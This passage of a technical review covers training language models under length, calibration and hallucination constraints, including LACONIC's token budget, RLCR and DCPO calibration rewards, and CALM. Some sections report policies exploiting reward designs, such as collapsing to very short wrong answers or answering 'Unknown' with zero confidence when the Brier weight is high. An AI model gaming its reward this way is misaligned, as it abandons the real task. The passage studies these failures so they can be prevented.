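The corrected scores gave the highest win rates in all four cases. With FsfairX, for instance, Llama's win rate was 51.4%, compared with 41.8% for the original scores and 50.0% for the flat penalty. The win rate includes an adjustment for length, so a method that discounts length in training has an advantage on this measure.

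The correction does not cap length, however. Llama's answers ended slightly shorter than before DPO, but Gemma's still grew by 17 to 18%, so a developer with a fixed limit would also need a constraint. The flat penalty happened to keep both models near or below their starting lengths, but its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Huang and colleagues measured how much a reward model's rating of a chatbot changes when someone asks the chatbot to be brief or wordy. For one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, the change was 37.8% with or without the flat penalty and 11.8% with the correction. Any such correction can also fail once a policy trains against it, and in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment a length penalty increased overconfidence.

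A developer can let users set the output length instead of choosing one for everyone. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained models to obey a length limit stated in the prompt. These models outperformed GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral on prompts with such limits.

### When preference training shortens too much

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several newer reward models penalise verbosity, because their developers curated the training data to remove the earlier preference for length. Some now score a concise wrong answer above a correct one. A flat length penalty would make this worse, so it helps to measure the direction of the bias before correcting it.

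*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) reports the same reversal in training. Qian tried to make Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, write Chinese that sounded less machine-made. A language model chose between pairs of short essays, and Qian used its choices directly as DPO pairs. Training on 240 pairs cut the median essay from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300.

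The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs, even though the essays in each pair differed by at most 100 characters. Balancing lengths over the whole dataset didn't help, because DPO learns from the difference within each pair. Qian then kept only pairs that differed by at most 30 characters, but the model's essays were still too short, probably because the judge also favoured colloquial writing, which tends to be brief.

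Qian set an acceptable length band before training, and the 75-character model failed it before any blind evaluation of quality. With only an upper limit of 300 characters, the model would have passed. Dhillon and colleagues enforced their length bands during training, but Qian only checked the finished model against the band, and so had to find a fix separately.

The repair added a supervised term that raises the probability of the preferred essay itself, not just its lead over the other one. At a weight of 0.3, the essays grew longer but lost the improvement in style, while at 0.1 they kept it. Qian reports the accepted model's median essay length as 213 characters in the text and 156 in the results table, both shorter than the starting model's. The accepted model's essays won 77% of blind comparisons with the starting model's, counting ties as half, but there were only 24 comparisons and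 a language model judged them.

### How LACONIC enforces a token budget

For reasoning models, *LACONIC* sets a budget $B$ for the average response length and adjusts a multiplier during training, as in the basic method described earlier. It makes two changes. The first is a clipped cost, which is zero for any response within the budget:

$$c(x,y)=\max\Big(\frac{L(y)-B}{B},\;0\Big)$$

$L(y)$ is the response length in tokens. The policy trains with GRPO on $r-\lambda c$, where the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second change is a ceiling $\Lambda$ on the multiplier:

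$$\lambda\leftarrow\min\Big(\Lambda,\;\max\Big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\Big(\frac{\bar L}{B}-1\Big)\Big)\Big)$$

The multiplier still depends on the batch's true average length $\bar L$, in which short responses offset long ones. Only the policy's reward uses the clipped cost.

Without clipping, the cost of a response is $(L-B)/B$, which is negative below the budget, so the policy earns extra reward for being short. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a multiplier of 0.6, a correct answer of 3,800 tokens has a cost of 0.9 and scores $1-0.54=0.46$. A wrong answer of 100 tokens has a cost of −0.95 and scores 0.57, so training favours the short wrong answer. With clipping, the wrong answer scores 0 and the correct one still scores 0.46.

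GRPO's standardisation probably makes the problem worse, because it cancels the multiplier in any group whose answers all earn the same reward. With the unclipped cost, the shortest answer in such a group gets a large advantage even if the multiplier is tiny. Clipping removes this pressure to be short when all the answers are within the budget, but not when some exceed it.

The collapse was clear in a run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a budget of 550 tokens, where training accuracy under the unclipped cost fell from 40% to 8% and the average response shrank to fewer than 10 tokens. The policy later recovered and finished almost level with the clipped version (37.18% correct with 576 tokens, against 37.24% with 566). On DeepScaleR-1.5B with a budget of 1,500, the damage lasted longer. The unclipped run ended at 47.37% correct with 3,281 tokens, and the clipped run at 48.33% with 2,119. Very short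 answers drive the multiplier down, so the collapsed run may have finished with longer answers because the policy spent much of the remaining training with little pressure on length.

The ceiling keeps a correct answer from scoring below a wrong one. If no response can exceed $L_{\max}$ tokens, this requires

$$\Lambda=\frac{B}{L_{\max}-B}$$

With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of about 4,000, the ceiling on the multiplier is 1, and a correct answer of maximum length scores 0 when the multiplier reaches it. For a budget of 1,500, the formula allows a ceiling of 0.6, but the step-size tests at that budget used 0.3 or less, so a correct answer of maximum length keeps at least half its reward. A low ceiling protects accuracy but weakens enforcement of the budget. *LACONIC*'s convergence proof assumes that the multiplier can bring the average length within the budget before it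 reaches the ceiling.

### What the budget achieved

*LACONIC* trained DeepScaleR-1.5B for 300 steps with a budget of 2,000 tokens and compared the result with several alternatives. L1, a method by Aggarwal and Welleck, rewards the model for keeping to a target length. The "Exact" version penalises any distance from the target, and the "Max" version treats it as an upper limit. ThinkPrune, by Hou and colleagues, lowers the maximum response length in stages during training, as *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with one answer counted per question:

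| Model | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, no further training | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| GRPO | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| L1-Exact | 44.56% | 3,904 |
| L1-Max | 45.42% | 2,231 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.71% | 2,819 |
| LACONIC | 50.28% | 2,462 |

LACONIC cut response length by 2,714 tokens, or about half, while accuracy fell by 0.78 percentage points. Plain GRPO, which has no length term, had already removed 1,692 of those tokens, probably because training cut responses off at about 4,000 tokens and a response without a final answer gets no reward. Compared with GRPO, LACONIC's budget therefore made answers 29% shorter and raised accuracy by 1.9 points. LACONIC also used 13% fewer tokens than ThinkPrune and was 0.6 points more accurate, but there are no error bars to show whether that accuracy lead would hold up in a repeat run.

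The average loss in accuracy is small, but the changes on individual benchmarks are larger. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points on AIME 2024 and 3.0 on OlympiadBench, the two benchmarks where the starting model used the most tokens. It rose by 4.1 on Minerva and hardly changed on MATH. A bound on average length lets hard problems take more tokens than easy ones, but under the clipped cost every token beyond the budget still lowers the reward, even when short answers to other problems have brought the average down.

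With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which starts from much longer answers, a budget of 1,500 tokens cut the average answer length from 9,940 tokens to 2,914. Accuracy fell from 46.71% to 44.63%. Training with GRPO gave about the same accuracy (44.53%), but answers averaged 4,892 tokens.

*LACONIC* also tested fixed multipliers on DeepScaleR-1.5B with a budget of 1,000:

| Multiplier | Correct | Tokens |
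|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.001 | 46.76% | 3,396 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 45.58% | 2,897 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 41.53% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive | 47.05% | 1,643 |

Training with the adaptive multiplier produced more accurate outputs than all three, and far shorter ones than the first two. This is a stronger result for adaptation than Kancheti and colleagues found. One possible reason is that an adaptive multiplier can reach exactly zero, while a fixed one always has its full effect in groups with equal rewards.

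The step size mattered little. With a budget of 1,500, step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01 gave accuracies between 47.6% and 48.3% and lengths between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens.

### Whether the budget held

During training, the average length settled near each budget. On the four benchmarks it was higher every time:

| Training budget | Average on benchmarks | Excess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 23% | 50.28% |
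| 1,750 | 2,410 | 38% | 49.11% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 41% | 48.33% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 64% | 47.05% |

The benchmark prompts differ from the training prompts. The average also gives each benchmark equal weight, so the 30 long AIME problems count as much as all of MATH. Averaging over questions instead would give a lower figure.

The other likely cause is the higher maximum length in the evaluation (32,000 tokens instead of about 4,000). During training, a response that would have run to 32,000 tokens counted as only 4,000 when the multiplier was updated. If only 2% of responses ran to 32,000 tokens instead of stopping at 4,000, the average would rise by 560 tokens, more than the excess at the 2,000-token budget. *LACONIC* doesn't separate the two causes, but running the 2,000-token model on the benchmarks with a 4,000-token maximum would.

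Judging by the table, a developer who needs an average of 2,000 tokens on these benchmarks would have to train with a budget of roughly 1,400. Finding the right budget would take some of the trial and error that a constraint is supposed to remove, though a budget in tokens is easier to adjust than a penalty weight. Training with the maximum length and the mix of prompts expected in use would be better, but slower.

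*LACONIC*'s main theorem doesn't address this excess. It concerns the reward lost by clipping the cost. Write $\pi^{\star}$ for the best policy within the budget, $\pi^{\sharp}$ for the policy that the clipped method converges to, $R$ for expected reward and $C$ for the average clipped cost. Then

$$0\;\le\;R(\pi^{\star})-R(\pi^{\sharp})\;\le\;\lambda^{\sharp}\,C(\pi^{\star})\;\le\;\frac{B}{L_{\max}}$$

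where $\lambda^{\sharp}$ is the final multiplier. The first upper bound follows because $\pi^{\sharp}$ is the best policy for the clipped objective at $\lambda^{\sharp}$, so $\pi^{\star}$ can beat it in reward by no more than its own clipped cost is worth. The second uses the ceiling and the fact that a policy whose average is within the budget can have only a limited share of very long responses.

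With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the last term is 0.5. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, so under the theorem the method's accuracy could still be 50 percentage points below that of the best policy within the budget. This is a very weak guarantee for a model that gets about half its answers right.

The middle term can be more useful. At these settings $C(\pi^{\star})$ is at most 0.5, so the loss is at most half the final multiplier. If a run converged with a multiplier of 0.05, the loss from clipping would be at most 2.5 points. Even this bound requires ideal conditions, in which every policy update finds the exact best policy and the average length falls smoothly as the multiplier rises.

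### Larger models and harder problems

*LACONIC* also tested a larger model, Qwen3-8B, training it for 150 steps with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Its outputs averaged 1,096 tokens across the benchmarks, much closer to the budget than those of the smaller models. Accuracy was 52.23%, compared with 55.00% for GRPO, which used 2,042 tokens. Accuracy again fell most on the hardest problems, dropping from 37.50% to 30.42% on AIME 2024. L1-Max did slightly worse than *LACONIC* overall, with 51.58% accuracy and 1,192 tokens.

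*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trains models of up to 32 billion parameters. It combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning under an adaptive length penalty, and shortened responses by 40% for Qwen3-32B and 28% for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy losses of up to 2.5 points. These results are an encouraging sign that larger models can do without much of their reasoning, but they don't show that a length budget would hold at that size, because the method sets a penalty rather than a maximum length.

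Several newer methods try to spare the hard problems by changing what a long answer is compared with. Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that depends on the response's length $\ell_i$ relative to the average $\bar\ell$ for the same prompt:

$$\hat r_i=r_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

With $\alpha=0.33$, the value Li and colleagues chose, a correct answer of average length scores 0.75 and one twice as long scores 0.60. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so the model gains nothing by shortening it. The reward must not be negative, or the factor would favour long answers. The chat experiments meet this condition because Li and colleagues convert the reward model's scores to values between 0 and 1 to make training more stable.

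On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, this method was more accurate than GRPO and produced shorter outputs. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 60.1% with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 for GRPO. On MATH500 it was 94.0% with 1,764 tokens, compared with 92.1% and 5,006. In chat, Qwen3-8B's answers stayed at 1,178 tokens instead of doubling, and its score on the difficult prompts was 92.8, slightly above GRPO's 90.6.

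But this method can't hold length to a set level. If every answer to a prompt doubled in length, the ratios and therefore the rewards would stay the same. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) also adapts to difficulty, by comparing lengths only among correct answers and scaling the penalty with the fraction of the prompt's answers that are correct.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) keeps a firm limit but shares it among several problems that the model solves in one response. The reward is the share of problems answered correctly before the tokens run out. Extra reasoning on one problem lowers the reward only if it prevents the model from finishing another, so a hard problem can use most of the tokens when the others are easy. Because the limit applies to the whole batch, a service that receives one question at a time would still have to check the length of single answers.

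## Bounding calibration error

A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, though it is enough for a token count. If a model states 80% confidence and its answer is correct, the 80% may have been too low, too high or exactly right.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the size of each group:

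$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, and $B_m$ is the set of answers in the $m$-th of $M$ confidence ranges, or *bins*. The accuracy and average confidence in that bin are $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. An example with 1,000 answers in four bins:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
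|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 60–80% | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 80–90% | 300 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 90–100% | 400 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.060 |

The ECE is 0.13. Because this model is overconfident in every bin, the ECE equals its average confidence (83%) minus its accuracy (70%).

ECE is awkward to train on because it doesn't score individual responses. It also depends on the bins, so a bound on ECE has to specify them. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 85% confidence and gets 95 right, then gives another 100 with 95% confidence and gets 85 right. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.10. With one bin from 80% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is zero.

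A low ECE also doesn't make a model's confidence useful. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. AUROC measures this separately, as the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties count as half, so this model's AUROC is 0.5.

### The Brier score

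The Brier score does give each answer a score of its own. If $q$ is the confidence and $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the answer costs $(q-a)^2$. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, saying 0.6 costs on average

$$0.6\times(0.6-1)^2+0.4\times(0.6-0)^2=0.096+0.144=0.24$$

Saying 0.95 costs $0.6\times0.0025+0.4\times0.9025=0.3625$. No other statement costs less than the honest one, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the general form, with $p$ for an answer's true chance of being correct:

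$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-a)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(q-p)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

In the example, the first part, $0.35^2=0.1225$, is the penalty for misstating the chance. The second part, 0.24, remains even when the model states the chance correctly. Calibration doesn't remove mistakes, and there is an argument that calibrated pretrained models must make some.

A developer should use the squared difference $(q-a)^2$ as a calibration penalty, rather than the plain difference $|q-a|$ that *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests. Under the plain difference, a model that is right 60% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.48 for stating a confidence of 0.6 but only 0.40 for stating 1, so it would learn to exaggerate.

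### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A model's confidence can be measured from its token probabilities or from a number it writes in its answer. For multiple-choice questions, Sahoo rescales the probabilities of the tokens A to D to add up to 1 and uses the largest. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because a model with high confidence in a fact may still spread its probability over many phrasings of it. When the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final answer can also be misleadingly high, because the reasoning usually determines the answer.

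Anyone setting a bound on calibration error has to specify whether it applies to the model's token probabilities or to the confidence it states, because the two can differ. Stated confidence is easy for users to read and doesn't require access to token probabilities, but it is generated text and may not match them. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics and measured both. Over five benchmarks, ECE was 0.248 for token probabilities and 0.372 for stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.53, respectively.

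### What a reward for correctness does

When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a wrong answer given with 95% confidence earns the same as one given with 5%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward does nothing to lower a model's confidence in its mistakes. The reward also encourages guessing, since a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and declining to answer earns nothing.

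Token probabilities rise more directly, because each update makes the successful responses more probable. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, average token-based confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so their claim that the optimum puts all probability on one correct response is too strong.

Higher confidence doesn't necessarily raise ECE, because accuracy rises too. Across the five benchmarks, ECE fell during GRPO training from 0.311 to 0.248 for token probabilities and from 0.435 to 0.372 for stated confidence. Ma and colleagues also report a measure restricted to overconfident bins, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities. By their printed formula, this measure can't exceed ECE, but both of these values do, so the ECE figures are safer to rely on.

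### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

$$r=a-(q-a)^2$$

A model with a chance $p$ of being right does best by stating $p$, which gives an average reward of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 95% gives 0.2375. With a reward for correctness alone, the average would be 0.6 in both cases.

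They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL term. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and for two-thirds of the questions they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on:

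| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, ECE fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose, but ECE rose on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. On HotpotQA, this model had a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same as a model that always output 100% confidence would get.

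RLCR had a Brier score of 0.21. Stating 62% confidence on every answer would have scored 0.235, so most of the improvement from 0.37 could have come from lowering confidence on every answer. But RLCR also had an AUROC of 0.69, so it did learn, to some extent, to give wrong answers lower confidence than correct ones.

Part of the calibration gain depends on the model writing out its uncertainty analysis. Without that analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, but its responses were 113 tokens long instead of 249. Limiting response length would therefore work against calibration, and length penalties can also cause overconfidence.

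GRPO's standardisation can interfere with a confidence reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models trained with GRPO to predict the probability of random events became highly overconfident, while those trained with PPO or RLOO were well calibrated. RLOO is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The experiments used a logarithmic score, but the Brier score shows why the division matters.

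Suppose an event happens 60% of the time and the model predicts about 0.6. Raising the prediction by 0.01 increases the reward by 0.008 when the event happens and reduces it by 0.012 when it doesn't. These changes balance on average because 0.6 × 0.008 equals 0.4 × 0.012. Dividing by each group's standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size, so the more frequent gains outweigh the losses and the prediction rises towards 1. Subtracting the group mean without dividing is therefore safer for a calibration reward. Omitting the division also keeps the multiplier from cancelling, the problem that led Girgis and colleagues to standardise each signal separately.

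### How large the weight can be

RLCR gives the Brier term a weight of 1. With a weight $\lambda$, an honest answer earns $p-\lambda p(1-p)$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0. The wrong answer pays better whenever

$$p<1-\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

At a weight of 2, the model gains by giving up on every question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. At a weight of 4, the threshold is 75%. An adaptive multiplier can easily rise that far if the bound is hard to meet.

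Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed this in Qwen2.5-3B on a similar version of HotpotQA:

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness, Brier weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness, Brier weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
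| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model trained with such a reward might end up answering "Unknown" with confidence 0. On the DeepMath problems, a weight of 2 cut accuracy from 39–53% to under 0.1%. The same weight made almost no difference on the BigMath problems, even on hard ones that the model usually got wrong. The theory shows when giving up yields a higher reward, but not whether a model will learn to give up during training.

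Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence without making wrong answers profitable. These suit a developer who worries mainly about false certainty, and they shifted the models in the intended direction. But training with the harshest one led to much lower accuracy on DeepMath, with 33% on the easy problems compared with 51% for the Brier term at weight 1.

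Ma and colleagues separate the two goals instead. Their method, DCPO, applies the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the reward for calibration only to the confidence tokens. The calibration reward then can't directly favour a wrong answer at any weight, although both kinds of token still depend on the same network. Results for Qwen3-8B over the five mathematics benchmarks, using stated confidence:

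| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR's accuracy loss is small on average but was 7 points on AIME 2024. Ma and colleagues attribute this loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Correct responses tend to have higher confidence, so lowering average confidence also makes correct responses less likely. Their proof is weaker evidence than the experiment, because it treats accuracy as a fixed target and does not account for the fact that raising accuracy would itself reduce overconfidence.

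DCPO's calibration reward uses the absolute difference between confidence and its target, which favours exaggerated confidence when the target is a single right-or-wrong outcome. DCPO partly avoids this by mixing that outcome with the share of correct answers in the group. Using only the outcome lowered accuracy to 58.7%, and using only the group's share raised ECE to 0.209.

### A temperature learned during training

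*Temperature scaling*, a common correction after training, divides the network's raw token scores by a number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly and lowers confidence. The developer picks the value that works best on some labelled examples, but that value may not work on other data.

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tune the model so that the adjustment carries over. Their method, CALM, uses a separate temperature $\tau_i$ and shift $l_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, so a token with raw score $z_i$ gets a probability proportional to $\exp(z_i/\tau_i+l_i)$. Training is *bilevel*, which means that one optimisation problem contains another:

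1. The inner problem trains the network's weights to predict the training answers under the current temperatures and shifts.
2. The outer problem chooses the temperatures and shifts so that the resulting model has the highest possible entropy on held-out prompts. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability.

Because solving the inner problem fully at every step would be far too slow, CALM takes a few inner steps to estimate how much further the training loss could fall. It then updates everything to raise entropy while keeping that gap small.

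Entropy has no direct connection to correctness. Raising it improves an overconfident model's calibration at first, but nothing in the objective stops the increase once the model is calibrated, and raising it would make an underconfident model's calibration worse. The method's constraint limits the training loss but sets no maximum for calibration error.

Jin and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions and tested them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using token probabilities:

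| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CALM | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

CALM did best on three of the four models. Its two largest improvements, on Llama and Mistral, are the least certain, because results for those models varied more between random seeds. Mistral also lost 8 points of accuracy. The search for settings allowed this because it picked the run with the lowest ECE among those that kept at least 80% of the original accuracy. The search also needs labelled answers, although the entropy objective does not.

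A version with a single temperature left Mistral's ECE at 0.314, barely below its starting value. So the experiments support learning many adjustments during training, but they don't show that one universal temperature exists. A fixed entropy penalty also did worse than CALM on all four models, even with a tuned weight.

When training and test questions came from the same collection, ordinary temperature scaling was better than CALM, with an ECE of 0.022 to 0.059 against 0.038 to 0.253. A developer who knows what questions users will ask and has labelled examples can therefore use the simpler method.

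### Outside the training domain

A calibration bound that holds on the training domain may fail badly elsewhere. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.03 on that dataset and 0.21 on the six others, so it would meet a limit of 0.05 only on HotpotQA. The version trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. Adding supervised training on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR lowered the ECE elsewhere to 0.18, but accuracy there fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

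*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found no such loss of average accuracy when supervised confidence training came before five different reinforcement learning methods. The supervised stage alone cut ECE from 0.34 to 0.14 on familiar tasks and from 0.47 to 0.25 on unfamiliar ones. It also lowered AUROC on the unfamiliar tasks from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model stated lower confidence, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Reinforcement learning afterwards improved that separation.

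*CALIBER* (2026) trains models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. Training this way on mathematics improved calibration on science and trivia questions, but errors remained, and calibration was harder on the obscure facts in SimpleQA. Using a larger model therefore doesn't eliminate calibration error.

Later training can also undo calibration. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), a model trained first on tool use and then on chemistry kept its capability but had an ECE of 0.513 on chemistry questions. A developer should measure calibration again after every round of training, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

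### From a reward to a bound

None of the methods above enforces a stated limit on calibration error. RLCR and DCPO reward calibration, and CALM raises entropy. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) shows that *label smoothing*, which trains the model towards targets slightly below 100%, acts as a fixed penalty on differences between token scores. With each method, the developer measures the resulting ECE afterwards.

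Sahoo proposes an actual bound, enforced with a multiplier, but did not test it:

$$\mathrm{ECE}(\pi)\le\mathrm{ECE}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted increase over the reference model. The Brier score is a plain average, so a bound on it would be easier to enforce, but it wouldn't reliably limit miscalibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence to its answers has a Brier score of 0.24, and so does a model that is right 76% of the time and always assigns 100%. If training turned the first into the second, ECE would rise from 0 to 0.24 without violating a Brier bound set at the reference level.

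Subtracting the unavoidable part, $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$, would solve this. ECE can't exceed the square root of the remainder, so keeping the remainder below 0.0025 would keep ECE below 0.05. But nobody observes the true chance $p$ for each answer.

A more practical design uses the Brier score to train the policy and ECE to adjust the multiplier:

1. Train on $r-\lambda(q-a)^2$, where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Don't divide by the group's standard deviation.
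2. At regular intervals, measure ECE on labelled questions kept out of training.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if ECE is above the bound and lower it if ECE is below, but never let $\lambda$ exceed 1.

If $\lambda$ stays at 1 while ECE remains too high, this reward can't enforce the bound, and the developer could try starting with supervised training or using DCPO's separation. The Brier term also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones, which a bound on ECE alone doesn't require. The experiments support the separate parts of this design but don't show that ECE would settle at the bound when they are combined.

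The measurement in step 2 needs thousands of answers. Random error raises the measured ECE because chance deviations in either direction add to the total. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and right about 60% of the time in every bin. Its measured ECE would average about 0.14 with 64 answers in eight equal bins, about 0.04 with 1,000 answers in ten bins, and about 0.01 with 10,000. A single training batch of 64 answers is therefore too small to check a bound of 0.05.

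The average Brier score has no such upward error, but it can still be noisy. Suppose a model always assigns its answers a 95% probability of being correct and is right 60% of the time. Estimating its average Brier score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 7,500 independent answers. If it assigned 60% instead, with the same accuracy, about 370 would be enough.

A bound relative to the reference model requires even more data, because both measurements have errors. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B to agree with false answers and tested it on 1,000 questions. ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, but the 95% interval for the first figure alone ran from 0.075 to 0.126. He estimates that detecting a change this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. Calculating from his intervals gives more than 70,000 if the errors in the two measurements are independent. Testing both models on the same questions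 reduces that number by an amount that depends on how similar their errors are.

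## Bounding the hallucination rate

A model with perfectly calibrated confidence can still make many false statements. To make fewer, it has to know more or decline more questions.

### What to count

Suppose a model faces 100 factual questions, gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate depends on the denominator:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All questions | 10% |
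| Questions the model answered | 14% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 25% |

The first rate fits a bound such as "at most 10% of responses", because it counts how often users receive a false answer. Users can judge from the second how far to trust an answer. The third, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses for its leaderboard of factual recall, measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. This rate can be very high even for a knowledgeable model. A model that gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong, and declines none, has a rate of 100%.

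For long answers, the hallucination rate can be either the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain a false claim. Suppose 100 biographies contain 20 claims each, and 40 of the 2,000 claims are false. The rate per claim is 2%. The rate per answer is 40% if each false claim is in a different biography, but 4% if four biographies contain ten false claims each.

A bound on the hallucination rate per claim has to specify whether the rate is pooled over all claims or averaged across responses. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), the untrained Qwen3-8B wrote biographies with an average of 30.0 claims, of which 8.8 were correct. Pooling all the claims gives a rate of 71%, but the paper reports 76.2%, probably because it averages the rates of individual biographies, which gives short, mostly false biographies as much weight as long ones.

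### Measuring it during training

For short questions, a program or a judge model can compare each answer with a stored reference answer. Long answers have no single correct wording, so Chen and colleagues check them against documents:

1. Before training, search the web for each prompt, using a reference response as the query. Keep up to 10 pages, and drop the prompt if there are fewer than three.
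2. During training, find the eight passages in those pages that best match the model's response.
3. Have a 32-billion-parameter model look for contradictions between the response and the passages.

The reward is 1 if there is no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Checking the whole response at once made training two to four times faster than extracting claims and checking them separately.

This check is more lenient than the later test. In training, an invented detail passes if none of the passages mentions it, while the test counts any unsupported claim as false. Dropping prompts with few web pages also removes obscure topics, where a model is most likely to invent things. A multiplier based on the training check could therefore hold the rate measured in training at its bound while the tested rate stayed well above it.

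Using a judge model without documents takes less compute but may reward qualities other than accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a judge's rating of overall quality, the share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a 10-point scale. A judge that scores only factual errors might do better, but its mistakes would still distort the measured rate.

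### Why pretrained models invent rare facts

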